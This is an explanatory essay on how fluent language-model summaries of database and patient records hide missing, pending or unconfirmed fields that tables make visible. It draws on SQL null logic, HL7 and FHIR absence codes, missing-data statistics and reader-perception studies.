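# How fluent summaries hide missing data that tables show

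## A record, its table and its summary

Databases store information about people, things and events as records, and people increasingly read those records through summaries that a language model writes. Records are often incomplete, perhaps because a laboratory hasn't finished a test, a clerk skipped a question, or nobody has confirmed a diagnosis that is already on file. In a table, the reader can see which fields are empty. A summary of the same record can read smoothly without mentioning them, and sometimes it includes a plausible value, or a "no", that nobody entered. This matters when someone acts on the summary without checking the record, as a doctor might before prescribing a drug.

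A record is a set of fields about one person, thing or event. Each field has a name, such as "date of birth", and room for a value, such as 4 March 1959. Records of the same kind share the same fields, so a database can keep them in a table with one row per record and one column per field. Where a field has no value, the database stores a marker called a null, which is different from a zero or a "no". A 0 in the field "previous admissions" means someone has established that the patient was never in hospital before, while a null means the database has no number. "Gap" is a broader term for any field that is empty, pending or never collected, whatever the reason.

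### How language models come to summarize records

The basic procedure is the same everywhere. Software fetches part of a database, converts it into text and passes it to the model with an instruction. The model then writes sentences. Three uses are common.

In a chat over a database, the user types a question in ordinary language. The model translates it into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases, and can run the query for the user, as *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes. It then summarizes the results. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a tool of this kind that OpenAI's staff use on a data platform with 70,000 datasets. They list "unhandled nulls" among the common mistakes in data analysis that can "silently invalidate results". An average in SQL skips nulls, so a figure for a thousand customers may be based on six hundred of them.

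One of their screenshots shows the agent identifying a fault in the data. An employee asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December, and the agent answered that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and that the counts were too low. The figure alone would have looked like a fall in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* announced a similar agent for customers, which connects to a firm's own databases and answers questions from people who don't write queries.

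A patient-chart summary draws on the electronic health record, the hospital's file of a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. Such summaries are already routine. Epic, which sells health-record software, reported in early 2026 that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature, Insights, more than 16 million times a month. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries were the most frequent task in ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians chat with a patient's record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that summarizing, looking things up and drafting notes made up over 70% of what physicians did with an assistant during its pilot at a European university hospital. Duke's equivalent, Scout, takes instructions such as "summarize this admission",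 and 2,635 people gave it 80,465 tasks over 11 months, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

General chatbots can now access the same charts. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists example questions for clinicians, such as what has changed since the last visit and which follow-ups or unresolved issues to be aware of. OpenAI's help page, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, says that the available information depends on the hospital's configuration and the user's permissions, and tells users to review the source record before relying on an answer. A field that is filled in the hospital's own system can therefore be blank in the text the model receives.

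Microsoft's *Summarize records with Copilot* describes a customer-record overview in Dynamics 365 Sales, which sales staff use to track customers and deals. The summary of a possible sale includes the estimated revenue, the expected closing date and the key contact, "if the information is available in the opportunity record". The page describes no wording for missing information. Yet the software works from a definite list of fields. *Configure fields for generating summaries and recent changes* explains that an administrator can choose at least four and at most 15 fields for each type of summary. The product does point out blanks in one case. When a salesperson links a new lead to an existing contact, the new summary has a section headed "Add missing info", with the contact's phone numbers and postal code ready to copy across.

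HubSpot's *Summarize a record* describes a summary that combines a table of the record's properties with paragraphs about notes and activities. The table's properties depend partly on the data in the record, so an empty property may be missing from the table too.

### One record in two forms

The patient in the following record is invented. The record has nine fields, and bisoprolol is a common heart and blood-pressure drug.

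| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | 67 |
| Complaint | Breathlessness |
| Blood pressure | 150/92 |
| Medicine | Bisoprolol |
| Previous surgery | None |
| Allergies | |
| Smoking | Not asked |
| Kidney function test | Pending |
| Heart failure | Provisional |

A fluent summary of it might run like this:

> A 67-year-old with heart failure and no known allergies presents with breathlessness. The patient is a former smoker, has a blood pressure of 150/92 and takes bisoprolol.

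The paragraph is grammatical, well ordered and much like what a busy doctor would write. Age, complaint, blood pressure and medicine are unchanged from the record, but the other five fields are not.

The allergies field is empty, but the summary contains the phrase "no known allergies". Clinicians write that phrase after they have asked, which makes it a *recorded negative*, an entry showing that someone checked and found nothing. The record has a recorded negative for previous surgery ("none") but not for allergies. An *unsupported "no"* is a gap that appears in the summary as a negative finding, with nothing in the record to justify it. It is hard to distinguish from a recorded negative in the summary, where "no known allergies" and "no previous surgery" have the same form, but the table shows a blank for allergies and "none" for surgery.

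The smoking field contains "not asked", but the summary has "former smoker". This is a *filled gap*, a value in the summary that the record does not contain. It is harder to catch because it is plausible for a breathless person of 67. If the model had written "non-smoker", that would have been another unsupported "no".

The summary doesn't mention the kidney test, so the missing result is an *undisclosed gap*. This omission doesn't make the summary false, but kidney function affects which heart drugs a doctor can safely give and at what dose, and nothing in the summary prompts a reader to wait for the result. If the summary had included "a kidney function test is pending", the missing result would have been a *disclosed gap*.

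The heart failure field has an entry rather than a gap, but the entry is marked as provisional, meaning that somebody suspects heart failure and nobody has yet confirmed it. An *unverified entry* is one that is present but unconfirmed. The phrase "a 67-year-old with heart failure" states this unverified entry as fact, because it leaves out that the diagnosis is provisional.

The last item, previous surgery, has a definite answer in the record, "none", but the summary leaves it out. This is an *omission*, the loss of a fact that the source contains.

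### Why an omission is not an undisclosed gap

The summary omits both previous surgery and kidney function, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the missing information is in the record or doesn't exist yet. Checking the record would answer the question about previous surgery and show that the kidney function result is still pending, in which case the reader should follow up with the laboratory.

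The distinction also affects what a checking method can find. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) defines omissions as clinically important information from the record that is missing from the summary. Its software ranks the sentences in a patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include them, keeps the top hundred, and flags any that the machine-written summary does not cover. "No previous surgery" could appear on that list if a note contained it, but an empty allergies field could not, because it has no sentence to rank. The kidney test is a borderline case. Its field contains the word "pending", and software of this kind might well flag a summary that leaves the word out, but the field still counts as a gap because it is meant to hold a result and doesn't.

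Methods that start from the summary have the opposite blind spot. Shah and colleagues check ChatEHR's summaries for hallucinations, which have no support in the retrieved text, and for inaccuracies, which contradict it. They estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Under their definitions, "former smoker" would be a hallucination, and "no known allergies" most likely would be too. The omission of the kidney test would not be counted, because there is no claim to check. Scout links every claim to the note or data point behind it, so a clinician who looked for the source of "former smoker" ought to find none. This safeguard has the same limit, because an omission contains no claim to link.

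Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, draw a comparable line for the reverse task, in which a model reads a document and fills in a set of named fields. Their scoring allows a field to have a value, to be explicitly null, or to be absent from the output. If the correct answer has a value and the model's output lacks the field, they count an omission. If the correct answer is null and the output has a value, they count a hallucination, which corresponds to a filled gap. Structured output of this sort also gives the model a cheap way to disclose a gap, since it can simply write null. Prose has no such marker. The writer has to find words, as in this version of the invented summary:

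> A 67-year-old presents with breathlessness. Heart failure is a provisional diagnosis. The patient takes bisoprolol, has a blood pressure of 150/92 and has had no previous surgery. The record has no entry for allergies, nobody has asked about smoking, and a kidney function test is pending.

So prose can include everything in the table. This version has 46 words, compared with 27 in the fluent one, and 19 of the 46 describe the three gaps.

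### The argument in four premises

The claim is that when a summary replaces a table, readers no longer see which data are missing.

1. A grid reserves a visible place for each field, whether or not the field has a value.
2. A paragraph reserves no such places, so a gap appears in it only if the writer spends a sentence, or part of one, on the gap.
3. Readers seldom notice the absence of something that has no place on the page.
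4. Language models seldom spend the sentence.

*Conclusion:* replacing the table with the summary lowers the reader's knowledge of what is unknown.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the two formats and would apply equally to a human writer. Premise 3 is a claim about psychology and premise 4 is a claim about how current models behave, so both need to be tested by experiment. The argument needs all four. If models regularly stated what was missing, the summary would convey the gaps about as well as the table does, though it would be longer. If readers checked every summary against a mental list of expected results, a doctor would notice that the kidney result was missing and look for it. If the table hid its empty rows, it would have no advantage over the summary in showing gaps.

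The conclusion applies only when a summary replaces the table. It does not cover a display that shows both, or a reader who follows each citation back to the chart. It holds even if every statement in the summary is true, as long as the summary fails to disclose a gap in the data.

"Knowledge of what is unknown" here means roughly that a doctor who has read one version of the invented record and put it away can list what nobody has yet established about the patient. From the table, the doctor could list the allergies, smoking history and kidney function, and add that the heart failure is unconfirmed. The fluent summary supports none of those answers. It leaves the kidney question open, so the doctor might still think to ask it. The doctor is worse off on allergies and smoking, because the summary has already given an answer and there seems to be nothing left to ask.

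## What an empty or unconfirmed field can mean

The allergies field in the invented record is blank, and there are at least six possible reasons. Perhaps nobody asked the patient, or a nurse asked and the patient didn't know. The patient may have told the hospital not to share the answer with other departments. The nurse may be waiting for a letter from the family doctor. The software may have dropped a penicillin allergy when it copied the file from the family doctor's system. Or the hospital may have moved its allergy list to a new screen years ago, so nobody fills in this field any more. In some fields, a blank is also correct. The date of the last operation would be blank in this record because the patient has never had an operation.

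The next step depends on why the field is empty. If nobody has asked, the doctor can ask now. If the software dropped the entry, asking the patient may help, but calling the family doctor is safer. If the column is no longer used, the answer may be elsewhere in the record.

*Time to Move on* (2026), a paper that argues for database query languages without nulls, cites a survey in which practitioners described 23 uses of null. Among the most common were to show that the field does not apply, that there is no information at all, and that a value exists but is currently unknown.

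The ambiguity also affects whether an answer is complete. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a results table whose only row lists John's pottery grade as null. The table looks the same whether John received no grade or received one that nobody entered, but an empty list of his pottery grades is complete only in the first case.

### Blank, zero, empty string and "none"

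A zero or a recorded negative, such as the "none" under previous surgery, is an answer that somebody has established, even though it can look like a blank or be treated as one.

An empty string is a piece of text with no characters. A web form may save one when a clerk tabs past a box without typing. On screen it looks like a null, but most database systems treat it as an ordinary value, so a search for nulls will not find it. Oracle's database, however, treats the two as the same.

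A field can also contain a value when the real information is missing. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021) uses the term "disguised missing" for such cases, as when a user leaves a form's default birthday of 1 May unchanged to protect their privacy. A table doesn't reveal this kind of gap any better than a paragraph does, because the cell is full.

### How a database reasons about a null

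The IBM researcher E. F. Codd created the relational model, the design behind SQL databases. In ordinary logic, a condition such as "this patient smokes" is either true or false. Codd's *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990) describes a logic with a third truth value, *maybe* ("unknown" in SQL), for a condition that depends on a missing value. If a condition is maybe, so is its opposite. The following table shows the results of combining two conditions, P and Q, in either order.

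| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | maybe | maybe | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| maybe | maybe | maybe | maybe |
| maybe | false | false | maybe |
| false | false | false | false |

The result in each row with a "maybe" depends on whether the missing value could change it. "True or maybe" is true because one true condition is enough. "True and maybe" remains "maybe" because the result depends on the missing value.

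Now take a table of four patients. Adams smokes, Baker doesn't, and the smoking field is null for Chen and Diaz. Someone runs two queries:

```
SELECT name FROM patients WHERE smoker = 'yes'
SELECT name FROM patients WHERE smoker = 'no'
```

The first query returns Adams and the second returns Baker. Neither returns Chen or Diaz, because both conditions evaluate to maybe for them, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. Joining the two conditions with "or" doesn't help, since "maybe or maybe" is still maybe. Searching for everyone who is not a smoker doesn't help either, since it returns only Baker. Chen and Diaz appear only if the query includes a separate test, `smoker IS NULL`.

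Someone who wrote up only the first two results might report that half the patients smoke, but the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

Codd admitted that the logic sometimes gives a wrong answer. Every employee was born before, on or after 1 January 1966, so a query for employees who meet any of those three conditions should return everyone. But if an employee has no birthdate on file, each condition evaluates to "maybe", and so does the combination of all three. Codd called this "incorrect, but not traumatically incorrect", and thought that warning users against writing such queries was enough for the time being.

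This behaviour is also evidence about what a null in SQL means. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) distinguishes three readings: a value exists but is unknown, no value applies, or there is no information about which of these is true. If a null stood for a definite but unknown value, comparing the field with itself should succeed, because any value equals itself. In SQL the comparison fails, so a search for patients whose smoking status equals itself leaves out Chen and Diaz. The paper concludes from this that a null in SQL does not mean that a value exists but is unknown. Most people, however, would read the blank in Chen's row that way.

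### One marker or two

Critics of SQL object that it uses a single marker for all these meanings. In his lecture slides *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, Darwen (2012) points out that there is only one null and asks how many reasons there can be for something to be missing. Darwen's frequent co-author C. J. Date has argued for dropping nulls altogether.

Codd proposed two markers for missing values in *SIGMOD Record* (1986), a database journal. An *A-mark* stands for a value that is missing but applicable, such as the invented patient's smoking status. An *I-mark* stands for a value that is missing because the field doesn't apply, such as the date of an operation that never took place. Anyone with permission to edit a column may replace an A-mark with a value when the information arrives. Replacing an I-mark needs special authorization, because a date of operation for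 someone who has had no operations would contradict the rest of the record. The logic then has four truth values: true, false, and a separate kind of maybe for each mark.

Codd defended the marks with an example about sales commission. Only some employees can earn commission, and a database that stores a zero for the others cannot distinguish an engineer from a salesperson who has sold nothing. It also gives misleading averages. If four salespeople have earned 1,000 each in commission and six engineers have zeros, the average is 400, and nothing alerts the user that the average should include only salespeople. With I-marks for the engineers, the result would itself be an I-mark, which would alert the user.

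Date's proposal at the time was to have users mark missing information with an ordinary value chosen for each column, such as "???" for a city. Codd replied with a table of five suppliers, one each in London, Bristol and Paris and two with "???". A search for suppliers not in London returns four of them, including the two whose city is unknown. For those two, the database has given an unsupported "no" to the question of whether they are in London, with no language model involved. The user could exclude "???" by hand, but would then have to keep track of the difference between "not in London" and "not known to be in London". Critics had objected to nulls because they imposed that same burden.

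Two marks can record only two reasons for a missing value, and adding more complicates the logic if it has to handle each one separately. Yue (1991), in *A More General Model For Handling Missing Information In Relational DataBases*, calculated that three interpretations of null may lead to a seven-valued logic. He thought this too complicated to adopt and proposed a simplification that returns to three values. Codd wrote that his own treatment of missing information had a less solid theoretical foundation than the rest of his model.

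Date's later alternative, in O'Reilly's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information*, has no nulls, uses only true and false, and can handle any number of kinds of missing information. *Time to Move on* also argues that reasoning about nulls does not require a third truth value, and cites a proof that any reasonable treatment of them in ordinary logic gives a query language as expressive as SQL's. Neither camp argues that a single marker adequately describes why data are missing, but standard SQL still has only one. If the reason matters, it has to be stored as separate data, as it is in health-data standards.

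### Codes for the reason

Health Level Seven International (HL7) publishes standards for exchanging medical records between computer systems. *NullFlavor* (2019) lists codes for why a valid value is absent in records that follow HL7's older Version 3 standards. *DataAbsentReason* (2022) lists codes for the same purpose in the newer standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). The table pairs the main codes by definition, though the definitions do not match exactly.

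| Why there is no value | NullFlavor | FHIR data-absent-reason |
|---|---|---|
| No reason available | NI | |
| A value should exist, but nobody knows it | UNK | unknown |
| Nobody asked | NASK | not-asked |
| Someone asked, but the source didn't know | ASKU | asked-unknown |
| Someone asked, but the source declined to answer | | asked-declined |
| The value may arrive later | NAV | temp-unknown |
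| Not available now, with no indication about later | NAVU | |
| Nobody carried out the test | | not-performed |
| No proper value exists | NA | not-applicable |
| The sender withheld it for privacy or security | MSK | masked |
| The source system doesn't support the field | | unsupported |
| A system or workflow error lost it | | error |
| The information is in the record's text | | as-text |

In the invented record, smoking would have the code NASK or "not-asked", and the kidney test would have NAV or "temp-unknown". No reason is recorded for the empty allergies field, so its code would be NI ("no information"), the NullFlavor default.

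The NullFlavor codes form a hierarchy. NASK (not asked) is a type of UNK (unknown), which is a type of NI (no information). Software that doesn't need the finer distinction can therefore treat "not asked" as "unknown" without introducing an error, but converting NI to NASK would be a guess.

Some codes mark fields that aren't really gaps. NullFlavor's TRC, for "trace", means that the amount is greater than zero but too small to quantify, so a summary that reported the result as missing would lose a positive finding. "As-text" means that the value is in the notes, so a model given only the table would wrongly report it as missing. HL7 warns that using "masked" may breach confidentiality, because the code reveals that the information exists.

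Neither list has a code for a column that nobody maintains. Someone has to enter a code, or configure software to enter it, and people who have stopped filling in a column are unlikely to record that they have stopped.

HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* tells implementers to distinguish between having no known allergies, leaving allergies out of a document (perhaps as irrelevant), and stating that nobody reviewed them. "No known allergy" should normally be its own entry, coded 716186003 in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. If nobody has asked, the allergy list should be empty and give the reason "notasked". Software that follows the standard therefore never has to infer "no known allergies" from an empty list. When the codes are absent, whether that inference is justified depends on how completely the source covers its subject.

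### Entries that nobody has confirmed

The heart failure entry has a value, so none of these codes applies to it. FHIR records how certain a diagnosis is in a separate field, verificationStatus, and HL7's *Condition Verification Status* (2020) lists six codes for that field.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unconfirmed | The evidence is not sufficient to assert that the patient has the condition |
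| provisional | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration |
| differential | One of several possible diagnoses, typically mutually exclusive |
| confirmed | The evidence is sufficient |
| refuted | Later evidence has ruled the condition out |
| entered-in-error | Someone entered it by mistake, and it is not valid |

"Provisional" and "differential" are types of "unconfirmed". The list for allergies is similar, but it lacks both terms and includes "presumed", for a reaction that the available information makes highly likely.

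A disease's name and its status are in different fields, so software that fetches only the name presents a suspected disease as a diagnosis. The error is worse when the status is "refuted", because tests have shown that the patient doesn't have the disease. HL7 says that systems must display refuted allergies, since it is useful to know that testing has ruled out a reaction, but the display only makes sense if it includes the status.

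A negative entry that has a status is especially easy to misread. Suppose a patient's record has the entry "No known allergy" and the patient then reacts to penicillin. Under HL7's rules, the old entry stays and its status changes to "refuted". Anyone who reads the entry without its status will wrongly conclude that the patient has no known allergies. The status field is also optional for allergies, so it may be empty.

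### Why blanks can bias an average

When a column has many blanks, it also matters whether the people with blanks differ from the others. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Here, M stands for the pattern of which values are present and which are missing, X_obs for the recorded values, and X_mis for the missing values.

- Data are *missing completely at random* if the pattern has nothing to do with any of the values: P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M).
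- Data are *missing at random* if the pattern depends only on values that the record does contain: P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs).
- Data are *missing not at random* if the pattern depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything in the record.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because it allows blanks to be much more common in some groups than in others, as long as the record shows which group each entry belongs to.

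A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients who smoke, 500 younger and 500 older. Half of the younger patients smoke 4 cigarettes a day and half smoke 16, an average of 10. Half of the older patients smoke 10 and half smoke 30, an average of 20. The true average for the clinic is 15. The record has everyone's age, but the number of cigarettes smoked per day is missing for 500 patients.

| Why 500 answers are missing | Average of the recorded answers | Average after giving both age groups equal weight |
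|---|---|---|
| Completely at random: a computer fault deletes half the answers | about 15 | about 15 |
| At random: nurses ask 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones | 18 | 15 |
| Not at random: in each age group, 80% of lighter smokers answer and 20% of heavier ones do | 10.2 | 10.2 |

In the second case the average is too high because 400 of the 500 answers come from older patients. The record includes age, so an analyst can correct for this by averaging within each age group first. In the third case the correction does nothing. The 250 younger patients who answered average 6.4 cigarettes, the 250 older ones average 14, and both figures are too low.

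The third case also looks harmless, because an analyst who compared the blanks with age would find half the answers missing in each age group, just as after the computer fault. The data alone can't show which explanation is right, so the analyst would need to know something about how the clinic collected the answers. A sentence such as "patients smoke an average of 10.2 cigarettes a day" omits even the count of blanks that would prompt a reader to ask about them.

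Hospital data are seldom missing completely at random. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan et al., 2019) cites an analysis of electronic health records in which a substantial portion of common laboratory values appeared to be missing at random instead.

### What a missing test can reveal

Doctors order tests for reasons, so the absence of a test can be evidence. Fleming and colleagues explain that doctors in intensive care often order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test, when they suspect inflammation or infection. If the record has no such result, the doctor may not have suspected either. This is called *informative missingness*. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) studies whether language models make use of it. The paper defines missingness as informative if M, which tests have results, and Y, an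 outcome such as death in hospital, are not independent given X_obs, the results themselves. Knowing which tests have results then improves a prediction already based on those results.

The definition differs from Rubin's third category, which concerns the missing value. For example, a doctor might order a test because a patient looks gravely ill in a way that no field records. The order then predicts death even if the test result is unrelated to how ill the patient looked.

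Fleming and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86% of them, the presence of the test in a patient's record, whatever its result, was significantly associated with the odds of survival. Fleming and colleagues also cite an intensive care study in which patients with more missing values in a severity score died less often, even after the researchers controlled for severity of illness.

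In a study of 8,983 intensive-care patients on heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, researchers measured how much a patient's clotting time changed between the reading before a given point and the reading after it. They compared points where another test was present with points where it was missing. The median change was 27.1 seconds when a prothrombin time, a second clotting test, was missing and 35.4 seconds when it was present. The medians were the same for the international normalized ratio, a standardized form of that test. Four other tests, three of which doctors use to assess liver damage, showed smaller differences in the same direction. Patients with missing results were on the whole more stable, which fits the idea that doctors order fewer tests when they are less worried.

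Some blanks result from how someone built the table rather than from a decision about the patient. Researchers often divide a hospital stay into equal time windows. If a laboratory runs a test once a day and each window is four hours long, one window in six will have a result and the other five will be blank.

Fleming and colleagues also describe a common practice in which researchers fill each blank with the patient's last recorded value and keep no note of which values they filled. The table then hides the missing data before a model summarizes it. Adding a yes-or-no column for whether each value was originally missing preserves this information. In the paper's experiment, which trained software to choose heparin doses, the extra column improved estimated performance under all four evaluation methods, though the gains were not statistically significant.

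A missing test result is weak evidence about a single patient. A missing sedimentation rate makes inflammation somewhat less likely, but the doctor may have forgotten to order the test, or the sample may have been lost. The record therefore supports writing "no test for inflammation on record" but not "no inflammation".

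## Why readers see a gap in a table and miss it in a paragraph

A missing result is useful as evidence only to readers who know it is missing. For example, a doctor has to notice that a patient has no sedimentation rate on file before asking why nobody ordered one. Whether readers know a result is missing depends partly on the layout of the page, which the argument's first two premises cover. The third premise is that readers seldom notice the absence of something that has no place on the page. This is a claim about people, and psychologists and designers have tested parts of it.

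### Observed, inferred and ignored gaps

*Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* sorts gaps by whether and how people notice them. A gap is *observed* if the reader can see it, as with an empty cell. It is *inferred* if the display doesn't show it but the reader can work out that something is probably missing. It is *ignored* if the reader neither sees it nor suspects it.

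A change of format can move a gap from one level to another. The paper illustrates this with the links between three items, a1 to a3, and five others, b1 to b5. Here are the links as a list of pairs:

> a1–b1, a1–b2, a1–b4, a1–b5, a2–b1, a2–b2, a2–b3, a3–b1, a3–b2, a3–b3, a3–b4, a3–b5

Here are the same links as a matrix:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | ● | ● | | ● | ● |
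| a2 | ● | ● | ● | | |
| a3 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The matrix has three empty cells, for a1–b3, a2–b4 and a2–b5. To find those missing links in the list, a reader would have to think of all fifteen possible pairs and check off the twelve listed. Someone who isn't looking for missing links has no reason to do that and may never notice the gaps. The two displays contain the same information, so the difference comes from the layout alone. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't report a test with readers.

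A paragraph resembles the list. Its statements follow one another, and if the writer leaves one out, the next simply moves up.

The paper's example of an inferred gap is a set of four intelligence reports. One describes calls from a shop owner's phone to two other numbers, and the others connect those numbers to two more men, one of whom allegedly trained with explosives. No report states that the three men are working together. An analyst might suspect it but can't confirm it by pointing to something on the page, as a reader can point to an empty cell in a table.

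People miss gaps either because the display makes them too hard to see or because they are concentrating on something else. For example, researchers looking for a treatment may study only people who caught the disease and never think about those who didn't.

Readers can see the blank next to "allergies" in the table of the invented heart patient's record. Almost any reader of the fluent summary would overlook that gap, and could at best infer that the kidney result is missing.

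### Experiments with charts

Most experiments on how people read incomplete data use charts. A chart is like a table in that its axis has a place for each minute or category, even when there is no value to plot.

For *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) recruited 303 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 87 graphs of tweets collected per minute over an hour. The researchers deleted up to 30% of the 60 values at random. They replaced each missing value with a zero, the average of the remaining values, or a point on a straight line between its neighbours, then drew the graphs in seven styles. Some styles highlighted the replacements with bright colours or error bars, and one left the missing values out.

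Some participants judged which half-hour had more tweets on average, and others judged which had the larger rate of change. Both groups also rated their confidence and the data's credibility, completeness and reliability on scales from 1 to 7. Song and Szafir combined the ratings for completeness and reliability into a score for perceived quality. The table shows some of the results for the question about averages.

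| Chart | How it shows missing values | Perceived quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Error bars, with the line running through them | 4.53 | 76.5% |
| Line | Error bars, with a break in the line | 3.85 | 76.0% |
| Line | Nothing, so the line breaks | 3.60 | 74.0% |
| Bar | Bars with error bars | 4.82 | 81.5% |
| Bar | Coloured bars | 4.71 | 83.2% |
| Bar | Dashed outlines | 4.32 | 75.4% |
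| Bar | Nothing | 3.60 | 76.4% |

A break in a line correctly shows that data are missing, yet people rated the data lower when they saw a break than when the line continued through estimated values. The lower ratings were partly justified, because the score includes completeness and data with gaps are incomplete. Ratings also fell as the share of missing values rose. Song and Szafir warn that error bars on an unbroken line may keep perceived quality high even as actual quality falls, which could bias decisions, but they say this needs further testing.

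The style of the chart also affected accuracy, but only for averages in bar charts. In the line graphs, accuracy did not differ significantly between styles. A missing bar looks exactly like a bar of height zero, so a reader can see the empty space and still misinterpret it. An empty cell in a table is less ambiguous, since a zero would appear as a 0.

A fluent paragraph is a little like the unbroken line because nothing interrupts it where a value is missing. Readers might trust it more for the same reason, but the experiment did not include text.

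Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, studied a longer task that did include some text. They asked 18 people to build the best stock portfolio they could from 81 anonymized companies, using a scatterplot that showed two measures at a time, such as earnings per share and price change over a year. The researchers had deleted some of the values. For nine participants, the plot left out any stock missing a value for either measure, and text in the corner gave the number left out. For the other nine, the plot showed those stocks at a position estimated from the three most similar companies, with error bars to mark the estimate.

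Six of the nine people who had only the number struggled to work out which stocks and values were missing. All nine found it hard to compare stocks, and they often abandoned their original strategy. Those who saw the estimates tended to keep to their plans and reported more confidence. One said, "I made a choice to minimize the unknowns." Ratings of mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups.

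The study had so few participants that it offers only tentative evidence of how people work. It also examined their decisions and confidence but not how well their portfolios performed, so the extra confidence may not have been justified. Still, the group with the number had been told, in a way, that something was missing, and it didn't help them much. A summary that ends with "some data were unavailable" has the same weakness, because the reader learns that something is missing but not what.

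*Visualization of missing data* (Alsufyani, Forshaw and Fernstad, 2024) surveyed 25 papers, six of which evaluated designs with users. It found that the best design depends on the task. In parallel coordinates, which draw each record as a line across several vertical axes, a separate axis for missing values works best for estimating how many there are, while leaving out the incomplete lines works best for spotting outliers. The survey concludes that the field is underdeveloped. Most of the evaluations are controlled experiments with numerical data, and their findings may not generalize because of the number of participants and the size of the datasets. Many of the surveyed papers use synthetic data.

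### Failing to notice what is absent

In both of Song's experiments, people learned from the researchers or the display that data were missing. Readers of a fluent summary usually get no such warning and have to notice the absence themselves. People are generally better at noticing and learning from what is present than what is absent, a tendency psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*.

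Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026), in *Making Absence Visible*, tested this with 100 people and three sets of bar charts, on energy sources, incomes and political regimes. Half the participants saw an invented place called E1 beside two or three real places, and the other half saw it beside the world average. Most of E1's total fell into one category, and others were empty or nearly empty. The researchers first asked how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. Then they showed the same charts again and asked what seemed to be missing from E1 or notably small.

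| Comparison | Answers mentioning an absence, open question | Answers mentioning an absence, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 30.7% | 88.0% |
| Two or three real places | 50.0% | 91.3% |

Half of the answers to the open question mentioned an absence when the comparison was a few real places, but fewer than half did when it was the world average. The difference was clear for energy but not statistically significant for incomes or regimes taken separately. Ben Shoshan and colleagues suggest that people who see a few examples notice absences more because they have to work out for themselves what is normal.

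The direct question practically prompts people to mention missing data, so the jump after it is less surprising than it looks. Answers to the open question may also understate what people notice, since someone may see that E1 has no hydropower and not think it worth mentioning. A language model classified the answers, and it agreed with a linguist on 92% of a sample of 120.

These charts had no nulls. E1's missing hydropower was a true zero, which is closer to a recorded negative than to a gap. Readers could tell from the comparison beside it to expect the category, but many still did not mention its absence. This suggests that readers can overlook an absence even when the page reserves a place for it, which somewhat weakens the case for tables. It also suggests that they would miss more absences in a paragraph, which has neither the place nor the comparison, but the experiment did not test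 that.

Consumer researchers have studied a closely related problem, *omission neglect*, in which people judge a product from a partial description without allowing for what it leaves out. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that Sanbonmatsu and Kardes published with Paul Herr in 1992. People read either a few or many favourable facts about a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about as highly and as confidently after reading a few facts as after reading many, even though they considered the missing information important. Their ratings became more moderate only when they were aware that important information was missing.

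The 2003 paper tests the explanation that people treat whatever a description mentions as what matters. In its first experiment, 171 students read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers took the comments away after 90 seconds and asked which features matter most when judging a bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. The difference was largest for those who knew least about bicycles. It was not significant for the most knowledgeable, but there were only 18 of them.

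In the second experiment, 83 students read a radio advertisement for a car, with its price and three good features. Some students' version also described a second car, with six different good features. Students who read about the first car alone rated it 1.29 on a scale from −4 to +4, while those who read about both cars rated it 0.66. The first car's description was equally short in both versions, but the second car's features drew attention to what that description left out.

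The third experiment comes closest to comparing a table with a paragraph. 98 business students read about three good features of a car, then divided 100% among a list of features according to how much each would determine their opinion of the car. One group's list had nine features, and the other's had only the three in the description. Both lists ended with "all other attributes".

| | List of nine features | List of three features |
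|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three described features | 34.7% | 80.8% |
| Importance left for everything else | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| Rating of the car, from −4 to +4 | 0.31 | 1.65 |

If students with the short list had kept the other six features in mind, they would have given "all other attributes" about 65%, but they gave it 19%. (The paper prints the two ratings in reverse order, but it is clear from the text that students with the long list rated the car lower.) Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found the same pattern in an older study of car faults. When they removed three of six possible reasons why a car wouldn't start, people did not move enough probability to "all other problems".

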